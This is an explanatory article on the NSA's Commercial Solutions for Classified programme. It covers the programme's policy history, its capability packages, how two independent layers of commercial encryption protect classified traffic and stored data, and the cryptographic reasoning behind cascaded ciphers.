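# Commercial Solutions for Classified: protecting secrets with two layers of commercial encryption

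## What the programme is and how it began

Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that gathers foreign signals intelligence and sets the rules for protecting the government's own secrets. It allows government bodies to send and store classified data with ordinary commercial products if they encrypt the data in two separate layers, following a design that the NSA has approved. Government bodies also still use the older method, which is equipment that the NSA certifies for protecting classified data.

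Many of the commercial products are familiar. The first issue of the NSA's newsletter for the programme's users, *CSfC Bits & Bytes* (2018), lists recent approvals that include Samsung Galaxy phones running Android 8.0, iPhones and iPads running iOS 11, and network equipment from Cisco and Juniper.

### Keys, certificates and tunnels

Encryption uses an algorithm and a secret number, called the key, to turn readable data into data that looks random. The algorithm can be public because only someone with the key can reverse the process. CSfC systems encrypt data with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose longest keys have 256 bits. A 256-bit key has far too many possible values for an attacker to try them all.

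Both ends of a link need the same AES key, and they usually have to agree on it over a network that others may be watching. They do this with a key exchange, in which each device picks a private number, sends the other a public value computed from it, and combines the public value it receives with its own private number. Both get the same result, which an eavesdropper who has only the two public values cannot work out with any ordinary computer.

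A key exchange alone does not verify the identity of the device at the other end, so the devices also use certificates. A certificate is a small file that ties a device's name to a public key and carries the digital signature of a certificate authority that both devices trust. Each device checks the signature on the other's certificate, then checks that the other device holds the matching private key.

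A tunnel is an encrypted path between two devices across a network that neither controls. The sending device encrypts each packet, including its original addresses, and places it inside a new packet addressed to the receiving device. The receiving device decrypts the original packet and forwards it. A virtual private network (VPN) gateway does this for a whole site.

CSfC systems rely mainly on three standards for encrypting traffic, and they differ in where on the network they work:

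- IPsec encrypts and authenticates internet packets between two devices. The outside of an IPsec packet is a normal internet packet, so it can cross any number of routers on the way.
- MACsec works one level lower, on Ethernet frames, the units in which data crosses a cable or a local switched network. It suits fast links between neighbouring devices.
- TLS works higher up, between two applications, such as a browser and a website. An observer on the network can still see which machines are exchanging data, though not what they exchange.

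### Classified information and the systems that carry it

The US government classifies information by how much its disclosure could harm national security. Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Within a level, compartments can further restrict access to people cleared for a particular subject. Agencies run separate networks for separate levels, and much of CSfC's work is to carry one such network's traffic across another network, often the public internet, without exposing it there.

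The programme is for national security systems. In its review of 2022, the NSA described these as networks that contain classified information or are otherwise critical to US military and intelligence activities. More than 50 departments and agencies own or operate these systems.

A Type 1 device is cryptographic equipment that the NSA has certified to protect classified information by itself. Under the official definition, its makers develop it through established NSA processes, using algorithms the agency has approved, for systems that need the most stringent protection. This definition also appears in *NSA-Approved Commercial Solution Guidance* (2012), from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that makes policy for these systems.

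### The founding claim

The programme is based on the premise that "properly configured, layered solutions can provide adequate protection of classified data", as the NSA writes on its current overview page.

The claim in that sentence is about layers, and it gives no single commercial product the standing of a Type 1 device. The NSA's first design document for linking sites, the *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSFC) Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012), says: "No single product shall be used to protect classified information alone." The claim also depends on the customer configuring the layers correctly, and it promises only "adequate" protection, which is weaker than saying that two commercial layers equal one certified device.

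In a 2012 web page, *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program*, the NSA gave speed as the reason for the programme. Its customers increasingly needed the newest commercial hardware and software immediately, it wrote, and layered commercial products would give them a system they could field "in months, not years". That phrase, still on the overview page in 2026, states an aim, and neither version of the page gives measured times from order to operation. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the NSA says only that competition between suppliers and products that scale quickly may save money.

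The NSA writes capability packages, each of which sets the design and configuration rules for one kind of system without naming products. It also keeps a Components List of commercial products that have passed independent testing and that customers may use in these designs. The customer, or a contractor acting as integrator, picks products from the list and builds the system. An authorizing official in the customer's organisation then accepts the risk of operating it, and the customer registers it with the NSA.

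### From a web page to government policy

The programme was running by 2012, though accounts sometimes give a later start. For example, Davis (2020) wrote in *Is the CSfC Program Growing?*, an article for the defence manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, that the NSA established it in 2014.

The NSA posted its web page for CSfC on 21 March 2012. The surviving copy was last changed on 14 August 2012, so some of its wording may date from that summer. By then the page had instructions for vendors on getting a product listed, and it offered two packages. One was a draft for connecting sites, open for public comment. The other, at version 1.1, covered secure voice calls from mobile devices.

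Government-wide guidance came on 6 June 2012, in the CNSS memorandum that also defines Type 1. Instead of the programme's name, the memorandum used a new term, "NSA-Approved Commercial Solution", for a layered combination of commercial security products that meets NSA requirements. It stated that such a combination may replace a certified government product, which gave agencies grounds to use commercial encryption where they would otherwise have needed government equipment. The memorandum took its authority from National Security Directive 42, which President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1990 and which assigns responsibility for securing national security systems.

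Version 1.0 of the multi-site package followed on 17 August 2012. It drew on lessons from three proof-of-concept demonstrations in which layered commercial products had protected classified information using public algorithms. The design placed two VPN devices at each site, each running its own IPsec tunnel, so data crossed the outside network inside both tunnels. The NSA required the two devices to come from different vendors and to run on separate hardware with different operating systems. Two separate certificate authorities supplied their certificates.

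CNSS Policy 11, which the NSA dates to 1 June 2013, established a preference for layered commercial products in protecting information on national security systems, and set procedures for evaluating and buying them. The 2012 memorandum had been advisory, but CNSS Policy 7, of 9 December 2015, set binding rules for CSfC itself. The policy applies to every department and agency that uses, tests or plans to use a CSfC system. It allows only products on the Components List to protect classified data in such a system, and requires the NSA's Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems to approve each capability package and every system to be registered.

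The NSA's briefing slides, *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, show the programme's full legal chain. It begins with presidential authority, under Executive Order 12333 and National Security Directive 42, and includes no act of Congress. CNSS policies apply that authority across the government, and the NSA's capability packages turn the policies into technical requirements. Finally, the customer builds a system under its own authorizing official.

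### From Suite B to CNSA

The algorithms have changed more than the idea of layering. The 2012 package used Suite B, a set of public algorithms in two strengths. For data up to Secret, a system could use AES with 128-bit keys for encryption, the elliptic curve P-256 for key exchange and signatures, and SHA-256 for checksums. Top Secret data required AES with 256-bit keys, the larger curve P-384 and SHA-384. An elliptic curve is a mathematical structure that devices use to compute their public values, and a larger curve makes it harder to work back from those values to the private number.

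The Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite replaced Suite B after a CNSS advisory memorandum of 2015. The committee issued a formal policy, *Use of Public Standards for Secure Information Sharing* (CNSS Policy 15), on 20 October 2016. According to the policy's foreword, an analysis of quantum computing led to the change in authorised algorithms. A sufficiently large quantum computer could recover the private numbers behind today's key exchanges and signatures.

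As the NSA now describes it, the first CNSA suite, CNSA 1.0, sets a single strength for everything up to Top Secret. It drops Suite B's lighter options and keeps AES with 256-bit keys and SHA-384. For key exchange and signatures, it keeps P-384 and also allows older methods, such as RSA, with 3,072-bit keys. A large quantum computer could break all of these public-key methods, so CNSA 1.0 was a stopgap. In September 2022 the agency released CNSA 2.0, whose public-key algorithms are meant to resist quantum attacks. At the time, it aimed to have quantum-resistant cryptography on all national security systems by 2033.

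CSfC is still making that change. The March 2026 versions of the mobile and campus wireless packages introduced CNSA 2.0 as an "objective" requirement, the NSA's term for a stronger option that customers should adopt where feasible and that a later version may make compulsory. A system can therefore still comply with those packages using the older algorithms.

### The packages in force

The NSA's *Capability Packages*, the web page on which the agency publishes the current versions, has five.

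| Package | Current version | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Access | 2.8.0, 27 March 2026 | Traffic between a phone, tablet or laptop and a classified network, across a cellular, wireless or wired network |
| Campus WLAN | 3.2.0, 27 March 2026 | Classified Wi-Fi inside spaces that the government controls |
| Multi-Site Connectivity | 1.3.0, 27 March 2026 | Traffic between two or more networks of the same security level, across an untrusted network |
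| Data at Rest | 5.1.0, March 2026 | Data stored on a device that is off, or on which the user has not yet logged in |
| Tactical | 1.0.0, 1 July 2024 | Traffic on portable network equipment in the field or on a battlefield |

The standards differ by package. According to the NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*, Mobile Access uses IPsec for the outer tunnel and either IPsec or TLS for the inner layer. Multi-Site Connectivity, the successor to the 2012 package, allows IPsec or MACsec for its tunnels. Data at Rest encrypts stored data in two independent layers. Its March 2026 version added a design that uses software full-disk encryption for both layers.

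The handbook describes only the first four packages. The Tactical package came later, for units whose needs the others did not meet, and the NSA lists a contact address for it instead of a download link. Five annexes contain rules that can apply to several packages. They cover certificates, shared secret keys, continuous monitoring, the detection of wireless intruders, and running several kinds of CSfC system on common infrastructure. The designs are largely public, but the agency releases each package's risk assessment only to cleared users, mostly over classified networks.

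Typical users are the Department of War (the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies, the military services and other federal agencies with national security systems. Private companies make components, integrate them, or operate such systems for the government as contractors. The NSA accepts CSfC for classified exchanges with foreign governments if the United States owns and operates every component, and it has been exploring arrangements in which the foreign partner would run its own end.

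### The "first option" rule

The NSA tells customers that its policy makes CSfC the first option to consider when they need to protect information. According to NSA slides, the rule comes from NSA/CSS Policy 3-14, which applies to the agency's own organisations, not the whole government. It requires NSA staff who are helping a customer to consider a layered commercial design first. The broader preference in CNSS Policy 11 applies to other departments.

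CSfC is considered first but need not be chosen, and the NSA says it has not replaced Type 1. The agency had already promised on the 2012 web page to "look first to commercial technology" while continuing to support customers whose needs only government equipment could meet. It says a customer may be able to replace its TACLANEs, a widely used family of Type 1 network encryptors, depending on the requirements and the authorizing official.

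### How many systems there are

Few public counts of CSfC systems exist. The most specific comes from Davis, who used NSA data to report 20 approved systems in February 2019 and 51 in February 2020. He called this a rise of 255 percent, but 51 is 2.55 times 20, so the rise was 155 percent. Another 45 systems were going through approval at each date. By February 2020, customers had also requested registration numbers for 47 more systems they had not yet submitted.

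The NSA reported in a July 2018 newsletter that registration requests had grown by 200 percent in a year. A year later, its *CSfC Quarterly Newsletter* (2019) reported the largest number of registrations in the programme's history. Mobile Access was the most common type, and Data at Rest was growing fastest.

Twenty approved systems is still a low figure for a programme that had been running for almost seven years and whose main selling point was speed. But the count is a poor measure of scale, since one registration may cover a handful of laptops or a network that serves a whole agency. The 2020 figures are also nearly seven years old and predate the Tactical package and every version now in force.

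## How data passes through two layers of encryption

A CSfC link between two sites has two encryption devices at each end. The inner device, next to the classified network, encrypts everything sent to the other site, and the outer device, next to the outside network, encrypts the result again. At the far end, a second pair of devices removes the layers in reverse order. The current Multi-Site Connectivity package still uses the basic layout the NSA drew in 2012.

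The devices divide the path into three kinds of network, which the NSA names by colour:

- The red network is the classified network itself, where data travels unencrypted.
- The gray network runs between the inner and outer devices and carries data encrypted once.
- The black network connects the two sites' outer devices and carries data encrypted twice. It can belong to anyone, and the customer does not have to trust it.

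Each site has its own red and gray networks. The two red networks must have the same security level, which for the NSA includes compartments and distribution limits as well as classification. The package therefore does not cover a link between a Secret network and a Top Secret one, or between two Top Secret networks with different compartments.

### One packet from site A to site B

The outer devices set up their tunnel first. The inner devices then run their own key exchange, whose messages cross the black network inside the outer tunnel. With both tunnels up, a packet from a workstation at site A to a server at site B travels as follows, if both layers use IPsec:

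1. The workstation sends the packet onto site A's red network, which delivers it to the inner device.
2. The inner device checks that its rules allow traffic between these two addresses. It encrypts the whole packet, addresses included, and places it in a new packet addressed to the inner device at site B.
3. Site A's gray network carries the new packet to the outer device, which encrypts all of it and places it in a third packet, addressed to the outer device at site B.
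4. Routers on the black network forward the third packet. They read only its outermost header.
5. The outer device at site B verifies that nobody has altered the packet, decrypts it, and forwards what it finds inside to the inner device over site B's gray network.
6. The inner device makes the same check with its own key, decrypts the original packet and releases it onto the red network, which delivers it to the server.

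The outer device treats the inner device's output like any other data, so a site's two devices do not need to share an encryption format or any keys. The inner devices at the two sites do have to work with each other, as do the outer devices. Not all commercial products of the time could interoperate, according to the NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012), which limited the sites' choice of devices.

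The tunnels authenticate devices, not people. When the packet reaches the server at site B, the tunnels have confirmed that it came through a legitimate inner device, but the server needs a separate login to identify the person who sent it.

What an eavesdropper can read depends on the network.

| Where the observer is | What the observer can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Red network | The whole packet, unless the application encrypts its own data | Nothing |
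| Gray network | Addresses of the two inner devices, an identifier for the inner tunnel, and the packet's sequence number, size and timing | The workstation's and server's addresses, and the contents |
| Black network | Addresses of the two outer devices, an identifier for the outer tunnel, and the packet's sequence number, size and timing | The inner devices' addresses, and everything hidden on the gray network |

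Even with two layers of encryption, an observer on the black network can easily see that two sites are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange.

### How much each layer adds

Each IPsec layer makes a packet longer. The table below shows the sizes of a 1,300-byte packet and a 64-byte packet as they pass through both layers. The sizes are for networks that use version 4 of the internet protocol (IPv4) and tunnels that both use AES-GCM, a way of running AES that encrypts data and protects it from alteration at the same time. They exclude the Ethernet frame around each packet.

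| Part of the packet, in bytes | 1,300-byte packet, inner layer | 1,300-byte packet, outer layer | 64-byte packet, inner layer | 64-byte packet, outer layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New IP header | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| IPsec header | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Initialisation vector | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Packet to encrypt | 1,300 | 1,356 | 64 | 120 |
| Padding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trailer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrity check value | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
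| Total | 1,356 | 1,412 | 120 | 176 |

The new IP header holds the addresses of the two devices at the ends of the tunnel. The IPsec header holds a four-byte tunnel identifier, which the receiving device uses to look up the right key, and a four-byte sequence number, which lets the device reject a packet that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The initialisation vector must differ for every packet encrypted under the same key, so that identical packets look different after encryption.

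The device encrypts the packet together with its padding and trailer. The trailer contains the padding length and the type of data inside. Padding rounds the encrypted part up to a multiple of four bytes, so a layer can add 54 to 57 bytes, depending on the packet's length. The integrity check value comes last. The receiving device recomputes it and discards the packet if the two values differ.

The 1,412 bytes on the black network have different levels of protection. Both devices have encrypted 1,304 of them, which contain the original packet and the inner layer's padding and trailer. Another 56 bytes have one layer of encryption: the inner tunnel's headers, initialisation vector and check value, and the outer layer's own padding and trailer. The remaining 52 bytes belong to the outer tunnel and are not encrypted.

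The size of an encrypted packet also reveals the approximate size of the original. An observer who knows the configuration can work out that a 1,412-byte packet contains an original packet of 1,299 to 1,302 bytes, unless the devices add extra padding to disguise the original size.

### Packet size limits

Most Ethernet links and most paths across the internet carry packets of at most 1,500 bytes, and computers normally send large files in packets of that size. Two layers of encryption increase a 1,500-byte packet to 1,612 bytes, which is too large to fit. The largest original packet that still fits after encryption is 1,390 bytes.

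A device can split an oversized packet into fragments, but the far end then has to reassemble them, and if one is lost, the others are useless. Some networks also drop fragments. The customer could raise the size limit on the gray network, which it controls, but usually can't do so on the black network.

Computers can often discover the largest packet a path can carry. They mark a packet as one that routers must not split, and a router that cannot forward it sends back an error message giving the size it can handle. These messages use a control protocol called ICMP. The NSA turned ICMP off by default in the 2012 design and left each customer's approving official to decide whether to allow it. Without the error messages, large packets can be lost without warning while small ones get through. A user might connect to a server without trouble and then see every large download stall.

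Engineers can avoid this by setting a smaller maximum packet size on the red network in advance. The 1,300-byte packet in the example has 88 bytes to spare after both layers of encryption. That is enough for the longer headers of internet protocol version 6 (IPv6), which add 20 bytes per layer, and for the eight extra bytes that IPsec needs to pass through many home and office routers.

The extra capacity that encryption requires depends on packet size. The two layers add 112 bytes to both the 1,300-byte packet and the 64-byte packet, which is an increase of about 9 percent for the larger packet and 175 percent for the smaller one. File transfers consist mostly of large packets, while voice calls, keystrokes and acknowledgements produce small ones. A link that carries many small packets therefore needs far more capacity than the same traffic would need without encryption.

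### Combining IPsec and MACsec

Either tunnel can use IPsec or MACsec. The NSA places the devices for both protocols in the network infrastructure, so computers on the red network don't need their own encryption software.

A MACsec device leaves a frame's two Ethernet addresses readable and encrypts the rest, including the IP header. It adds 24 or 32 bytes (a tag of 8 or 16 bytes and a check value of 16), compared with 56 for IPsec in the example above. A router cannot forward a MACsec frame because it cannot read the IP addresses inside, so the frame needs a path that carries Ethernet all the way to the other device, such as a dedicated fibre or a telephone company's Ethernet service.

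This leaves four combinations:

- **IPsec inside IPsec** can cross any network that routes internet packets, including the public internet. It adds the most bytes.
- **MACsec inside IPsec** can also cross the internet, but only with an extra step. IPsec tunnels carry internet packets, so other equipment must first wrap each of the inner device's Ethernet frames in one.
- **IPsec inside MACsec** suits two sites with a fibre or Ethernet service between them. The gray networks can contain ordinary routers, since the inner layer's packets have readable IP headers.
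- **MACsec inside MACsec** adds as little as 48 bytes and suits very fast links. It needs an Ethernet path between the inner devices as well as between the outer ones.

The last combination can also expose more information on the black network. If an outer MACsec device forwards the inner device's frames without wrapping them, their Ethernet addresses remain readable there. Wrapping each frame in a new one before the outer encryption hides these addresses but makes the frame longer.

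### Why the gray network is guarded as classified

Nobody on the gray network can read the classified data there as long as the inner layer of encryption works. But that is the only layer protecting the data on this network, so one flaw in the inner device could be enough to reveal it to someone who taps a cable. The NSA therefore requires customers to protect the network physically, with locked rooms and controlled cabling, as if it carried unencrypted classified data.

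A customer may not use the Multi-Site Connectivity design if its own classification rules make the addresses on the gray network classified. The inner device writes these addresses into a header that it cannot encrypt, because the gray network needs to read it. Only the outer device encrypts that header, so the addresses cross the black network with one layer of protection, while the programme's basic rule requires two for classified information.

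Data that starts on the gray network raises much the same problem. That network carries both user traffic and the messages administrators use to control the outer devices. Since 2012, the NSA has required customers to keep the two apart by using a dedicated management port on each encryption device. If one site manages the outer devices at several others, its commands start on the gray side, so they never pass through an inner device. The 2012 package required administrators to add a second layer of encryption to these commands, using SSH (a standard for encrypted remote logins), TLS or another IPsec connection.

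The package made one exception, allowing an outer device's own control messages and logs to cross the black network in a single tunnel. The NSA considered this acceptable "given the intelligence value of that information", which presumably means that an adversary would gain little from reading it.

### Firewalls at the edge and in the middle

In the 2012 design, both encryption devices had to block traffic to or from unexpected addresses and ports. On their outward-facing interfaces, they dropped everything except key-exchange messages, encrypted IPsec packets and a few approved control messages, so a separate firewall was unnecessary. Customers who worried about floods of hostile traffic could put a router in front of the outer device, and the NSA counted that router as part of the black network.

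The current package is stricter about the public internet. A customer that uses the internet as the black network must protect the traffic there with measures that include an outer firewall between the internet and the outer device. The firewall discards packets that could not belong to the tunnel, without reading the encrypted data. This gives the outer device fewer hostile packets to process and makes any flaw in its own filter harder to reach.

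A second firewall can sit on the gray network. An organisation with a Secret network and a Top Secret network at the same two sites would have to buy more equipment to give each its own outer tunnel. The package lets the networks share an outer tunnel if each red network has its own inner devices. A gray firewall then separates the security levels and passes to each inner device only the traffic meant for it.

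The inner layer already stops one level from reading the other's data, since the two levels use different keys. The firewall also prevents an intruder who has taken over the Secret network's inner device from sending packets straight to the Top Secret network's inner device to look for a flaw.

The main appeal of sharing is that it saves money. The NSA's Enterprise Gray annex covers running the site-to-site, mobile and campus wireless designs together to cut costs, with one central location managing the gray equipment. For campus wireless, however, the NSA says in the March 2026 version that it prefers separate wireless access systems when a customer has several classification levels.

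### When one device fails

In the simplest failure, one device stops working and traffic stops too, because the inner and outer devices are in series and neither can do the other's job. In its 2012 assessment, the NSA acknowledged that one failed component would probably interrupt service. It rated this a low risk, reasoning that no data leaks when a link goes down and that someone should notice at once.

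High availability is not a design goal of the current package. A second layer makes outages more frequent unless the customer pays for spare equipment. If each encryption device worked 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, a one-layer link with two devices would be down for about 17 hours a year, and a two-layer link with four devices for about 35. Customers who need higher availability can duplicate the devices in each layer. The NSA's annexes include options for keeping a site connected to classified resources and guidance on shared keys in high-availability systems.

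A device that keeps running but no longer encrypts is more dangerous. If an administrator's mistake makes the outer device forward the inner device's packets unchanged, the 1,356-byte packet from the example appears on the black network. An observer there can read the inner devices' addresses, but the contents still have one layer of encryption. The far site's outer device should reject the packet because it did not arrive through the tunnel. Filters on outgoing traffic may catch the fault sooner. The 2012 package required both devices to use such filters to look for traffic leaving outside the tunnels.

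If the inner device fails in the same way, unencrypted classified data reaches the gray network. The outer device still encrypts the data before it leaves the site, but people with access to the gray network could read it, which is another reason to guard that network as classified.

### When an intruder breaches the outer device

Outsiders can reach only the outer device, so it is the more likely target of an attack from the internet. An intruder who controls it can see everything on the gray network, including the inner devices' addresses, and can copy or block packets, but the packets' contents remain encrypted. To read them, the intruder must also break the inner layer, either by attacking the inner device or by finding a flaw in the encryption of the copied packets.

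An attack on the inner device may expose the intruder. In normal operation, that device should receive very little from the gray side apart from key-exchange messages and encrypted packets from its counterpart at the other site, because the outer device should have removed everything else. The NSA reasoned in 2012 that if the inner device's filter begins to log packets with unexpected addresses, ports or formats, someone has either breached the outer device or misconfigured it. The log cannot show which, but both need urgent investigation.

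The filter works best against an intruder who explores, since scanning the gray network for open ports would quickly fill the log. A more patient intruder could record the gray traffic and send nothing to the inner device, leaving the filter nothing to report. An attack hidden in a well-formed key-exchange message from a permitted address would also pass, because the inner device has to accept such messages to work. A log without warnings is therefore weak evidence that the outer device is sound.

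The 2012 package also required software on the management networks to detect changes to each encryption device's configuration. An auditor compared these changes with those that administrators had authorised. This check does not depend on rogue packets, and it can expose an intruder who alters the outer device's settings, but not one who leaves them alone. Customers could also add an intrusion detection system, which searches traffic for signs of attack. A system on the gray network had to be separate from any on the red or black networks, because a shared one would have created a path around the encryption devices.

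The NSA noted that the inner device is less exposed to attack from outside but more exposed from within, because it connects directly to the red network. An insider there can read classified data before it is encrypted, so neither layer prevents that person from copying it. The design does restrict where the data can go over the network, since both devices send traffic only to approved destinations at the other site. The programme also divides control of the devices among people in separate roles, and the inner and outer devices get their certificates from separate authorities.

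### Phones and laptops

The Mobile Access package replaces one of the two sites with a single phone, tablet or laptop. The outer layer is IPsec, and the inner layer is either IPsec or TLS.

The government's side is set up much like a site in the example above. A packet from a phone crosses the black network to the outer gateway, which removes the first layer of encryption. The gray network then carries the result to a second gateway or a TLS server, which removes the second layer.

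On the phone's side, by contrast, there may be no cable or separate box between the layers. If both layers run on the phone, the "gray network" is only a handover between two pieces of software, and the phone also holds the unencrypted data. An attacker who gains full control of the phone can read the data before the first layer encrypts it, and the outer firewall and the gateways can't prevent this.

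Some customers therefore put the outer tunnel in separate hardware that connects to the phone or laptop. The NSA calls this hardware a "dedicated outer" device and has published draft guidance on building user devices from separate pieces of hardware. The separation restores a physical boundary between the layers, so someone who breaks into the outer device from a mobile or Wi-Fi network still has to get through the inner layer. However, the user has to carry and charge another device.

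The inner layer can use either IPsec or TLS. An inner IPsec tunnel hides the addresses of the servers behind the second gateway from observers on the gray network. With TLS, they can see which server or TLS gateway the phone is contacting, and on which port. TLS adds fewer bytes than IPsec. TLS 1.3, the current version, adds 22 bytes to each record (the unit in which TLS encrypts data) and needs no second IP header. However, TLS protects only the applications that use it, while an IPsec tunnel can carry all of the phone's traffic.

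### Stored data

The Data at Rest package applies the same idea to data stored on a disk or in a phone's memory. A single device encrypts the data with the inner layer, encrypts it again with the outer layer, and stores the result. To read the data, the device decrypts the outer layer first, then the inner one.

Version 5.0 of the package had five designs, which the NSA's *Data-at-Rest Compliance Checklist* (2020) lists by their layers:

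| Outer layer | Inner layer |
|---|---|
| Platform encryption, which is part of a phone's or tablet's operating system | File encryption |
| Software full-disk encryption | File encryption |
| Hardware full-disk encryption, which the drive itself performs | File encryption |
| Hardware full-disk encryption | Software full-disk encryption |
| Hardware full-disk encryption | Hardware full-disk encryption |

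The newer design, with two layers of software full-disk encryption, needs no self-encrypting drive.

If a self-encrypting drive is the outer layer and file encryption is the inner one, an application encrypts a classified file before sending it to the drive. The drive then encrypts everything it stores, including that file, with a different key. A thief who removes the drive has to defeat both layers to read the file. If the drive's encryption is faulty, the thief can see the operating system, the ordinary files and perhaps the names of the classified files, but not the contents of the classified files. If both layers use full-disk encryption, a fault in one exposes no files.

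Curtiss-Wright notes that the protection covers only a device that is off or that nobody has logged in to. One of the package's use cases, "Lost and Found", concerns a device that has been out of its owner's continuous physical control.

Once the user has unlocked both layers, the device decrypts data on request. Malicious software running under the user's account can then read the same files as the user. Locking the screen may not restore protection, because full-disk encryption commonly keeps its keys in memory until the device shuts down. File encryption can restore protection sooner if the application discards its key whenever the user closes the file.

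## What a second layer adds to the cryptography

The second layer mainly protects against faulty products and human error. In its 2012 multi-site package, the NSA wrote that any single layer using Suite B algorithms "should be cryptographically strong enough" for the link. But a programmer may implement those algorithms incorrectly, an administrator may misconfigure a device, or an adversary may plant a flaw. With two layers, one such weakness is less likely to expose the data, provided the layers are independent enough.

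This reasoning distinguishes ciphers from products. A cipher such as AES is a mathematical procedure that is the same in every product. A product is the hardware and software that runs the cipher, and it also has to generate keys, check certificates and handle hostile packets. A gateway can run AES correctly and still generate predictable keys or let an intruder log in without a password. A second gateway from another vendor probably doesn't have the same fault, but a weakness in AES itself would affect every gateway that uses it.

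### The meet-in-the-middle attack

Two 256-bit keys might seem as hard to find as one 512-bit key. They are not, because of an attack that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977). It works on any cipher applied twice, if the attacker has some original data and the same data after both encryptions. If the inner and outer keys each have k bits, the attacker proceeds as follows:

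1. Encrypt the known original data under every possible inner key. Store each result in a table next to the key that produced it. This takes 2^k operations and 2^k table entries.
2. Sort the table so that any result is quick to find.
3. Decrypt the twice-encrypted data under every possible outer key, which takes another 2^k operations.
4. Look up each decrypted result in the table. A match means that the two halves have met in the middle, and gives a candidate pair of keys.
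5. Try each candidate pair on more known data to discard coincidences.

The total is about 2^(k+1) operations, while trying every pair of keys would take 2^(2k). With 20-bit keys, the attacker needs about 2.1 million operations instead of 1.1 trillion. For the older Data Encryption Standard, which has 56-bit keys, encrypting twice raised the number of operations an attacker needs only from 2^56 to 2^57. This is one reason engineers who wanted to strengthen that cipher applied it three times.

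For two layers of AES-256, the attack takes about 2^257 operations. AES works on 128-bit blocks, and matching on a single known block would leave about 2^384 false matches, so the attacker has to match on about five blocks. The table would have 2^256 entries, or about 10^77, while the Earth has about 10^50 atoms. An attacker with less memory can process the inner keys in batches, repeating the whole outer search for each batch. With room for 2^80 entries, this simple method takes 2^432 operations.

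On a CSfC link, the attacker would not need the table. The outer layer encrypts an inner IPsec packet whose header has a predictable format, and it also carries an integrity check value. The attacker can use either to check a guess at the outer key, and so can find that key first, remove the outer layer, and then start on the inner key.

| Method | Operations | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Search for one AES-256 key | 2^256 | Very little |
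| Try every pair of keys | 2^512 | Very little |
| Meet in the middle | About 2^257 | 2^256 entries |
| Search for the outer key, then the inner key | About 2^257 | Very little |

Against an exhaustive search, the second layer adds the equivalent of one bit to the key. This matters little because 2^256 operations are already far beyond any computer. Even a large quantum computer using the best known general search algorithm would need about 2^128 steps for one layer and twice as many for two.

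The key exchange is easier to break than AES-256. The best known attack on the curve P-384 by an ordinary computer takes about 2^192 operations, which is why the NSA rated the stronger Suite B set at 192 bits overall. Here too, the operations needed to break each layer add instead of multiplying, so breaking both takes about 2^193.

### What the cascade theorems guarantee

Cryptographers call a series of ciphers with independent keys a cascade. Proving that adding a cipher can't weaken the result turned out to need care, though the claim seems intuitive.

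In *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers* (1985), Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich argued that a cascade is at least as hard to break as any cipher in it. They showed that anyone with a method for breaking the cascade could use it to break either cipher alone. To break the inner cipher, the attacker encrypts its output under an outer key of their choosing and applies the method to the result. To break the outer cipher, the attacker chooses an inner key and treats the unknown data as if it were the output of the inner cipher. The method returns the input that would have produced that output, and the attacker encrypts this input under the chosen key to get the unknown data.

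In *Cascade Ciphers* (1993), Ueli Maurer and James Massey pointed out a gap in the second half of this argument. A method for breaking the cascade may depend on patterns in real data, such as the letter frequencies of English. The argument's made-up input has no such patterns, so the method may fail on it. The theorem therefore holds only if the attacker cannot exploit knowledge of what the data is likely to look like.

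As a contrived example, suppose every message begins with a 0. The outer cipher encrypts anything beginning with a 0 perfectly but leaves anything beginning with a 1 unchanged. The inner cipher only flips the first bit. The outer cipher alone would protect these messages perfectly, but if the inner cipher runs first, every message reaches the outer cipher beginning with a 1 and passes through unchanged. An eavesdropper can then read everything but the first bit, which is easy to flip back.

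Maurer and Massey proved the weaker but general result that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher, which encrypts the original data. In a CSfC system, that cipher is the inner layer. If the inner layer is sound, even an outer device built by an adversary cannot undermine the inner encryption, as long as the device does not have the inner key.

A stronger guarantee applies to two layers of AES-256. AES-GCM uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then flips each data bit where the stream has a 1. Two such layers give the same result in either order. Maurer and Massey proved that when ciphers can be swapped like this, the cascade is at least as strong as the strongest of them. A sound outer layer therefore also protects the data if the inner one is broken, at least on the black network.

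These theorems concern what an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted data, but the inner device can leak in other ways. If an adversary has tampered with it, the device could signal its own key by slightly varying the size or timing of its packets, which the outer layer does not hide. The theorems also prove only that the second cipher does no harm, not that it makes a sound first cipher any stronger.

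### Why the keys must be independent

Both theorems assume that knowing one key gives no information about the other. If that assumption fails, two AES-GCM layers could generate the same stream of bits and apply it at the same positions. The second layer would then flip back every bit the first had flipped, and the original data would cross the black network unencrypted.

Devices are unlikely to fail in quite that way, because each layer adds headers that shift the data. Milder forms of dependence are more plausible. For instance, if an administrator derived both keys from one master secret, anyone who stole that secret could compute both keys.

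CSfC systems avoid this by running a separate key exchange for each layer, with different private numbers. This separation depends on the quality of the devices' random number generators. If both devices used the same flawed generator, an attacker might be able to predict both sets of private numbers, even if both implementations of AES were perfect. That risk depends on how different the products really are.

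### When both layers use the same algorithms

The NSA's 2012 independence rules covered vendors, hardware and operating systems, but not algorithms. Both tunnels used AES, and the agency told customers to configure devices so that they could negotiate only Suite B algorithms. CNSA 1.0 made the layers more alike by reducing the choice of strengths to one. A customer can still use different public-key methods in the two layers, but AES is the only cipher in the suite.

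A mathematical break of AES-256 would therefore defeat both layers at once, a common-cause failure. Using a different cipher in one layer would remove this risk, but few ciphers have been studied as thoroughly as AES, and it is the only cipher approved for encryption in the CNSA suite. The NSA in effect assumes that AES is much less likely to fail than the products that run it.

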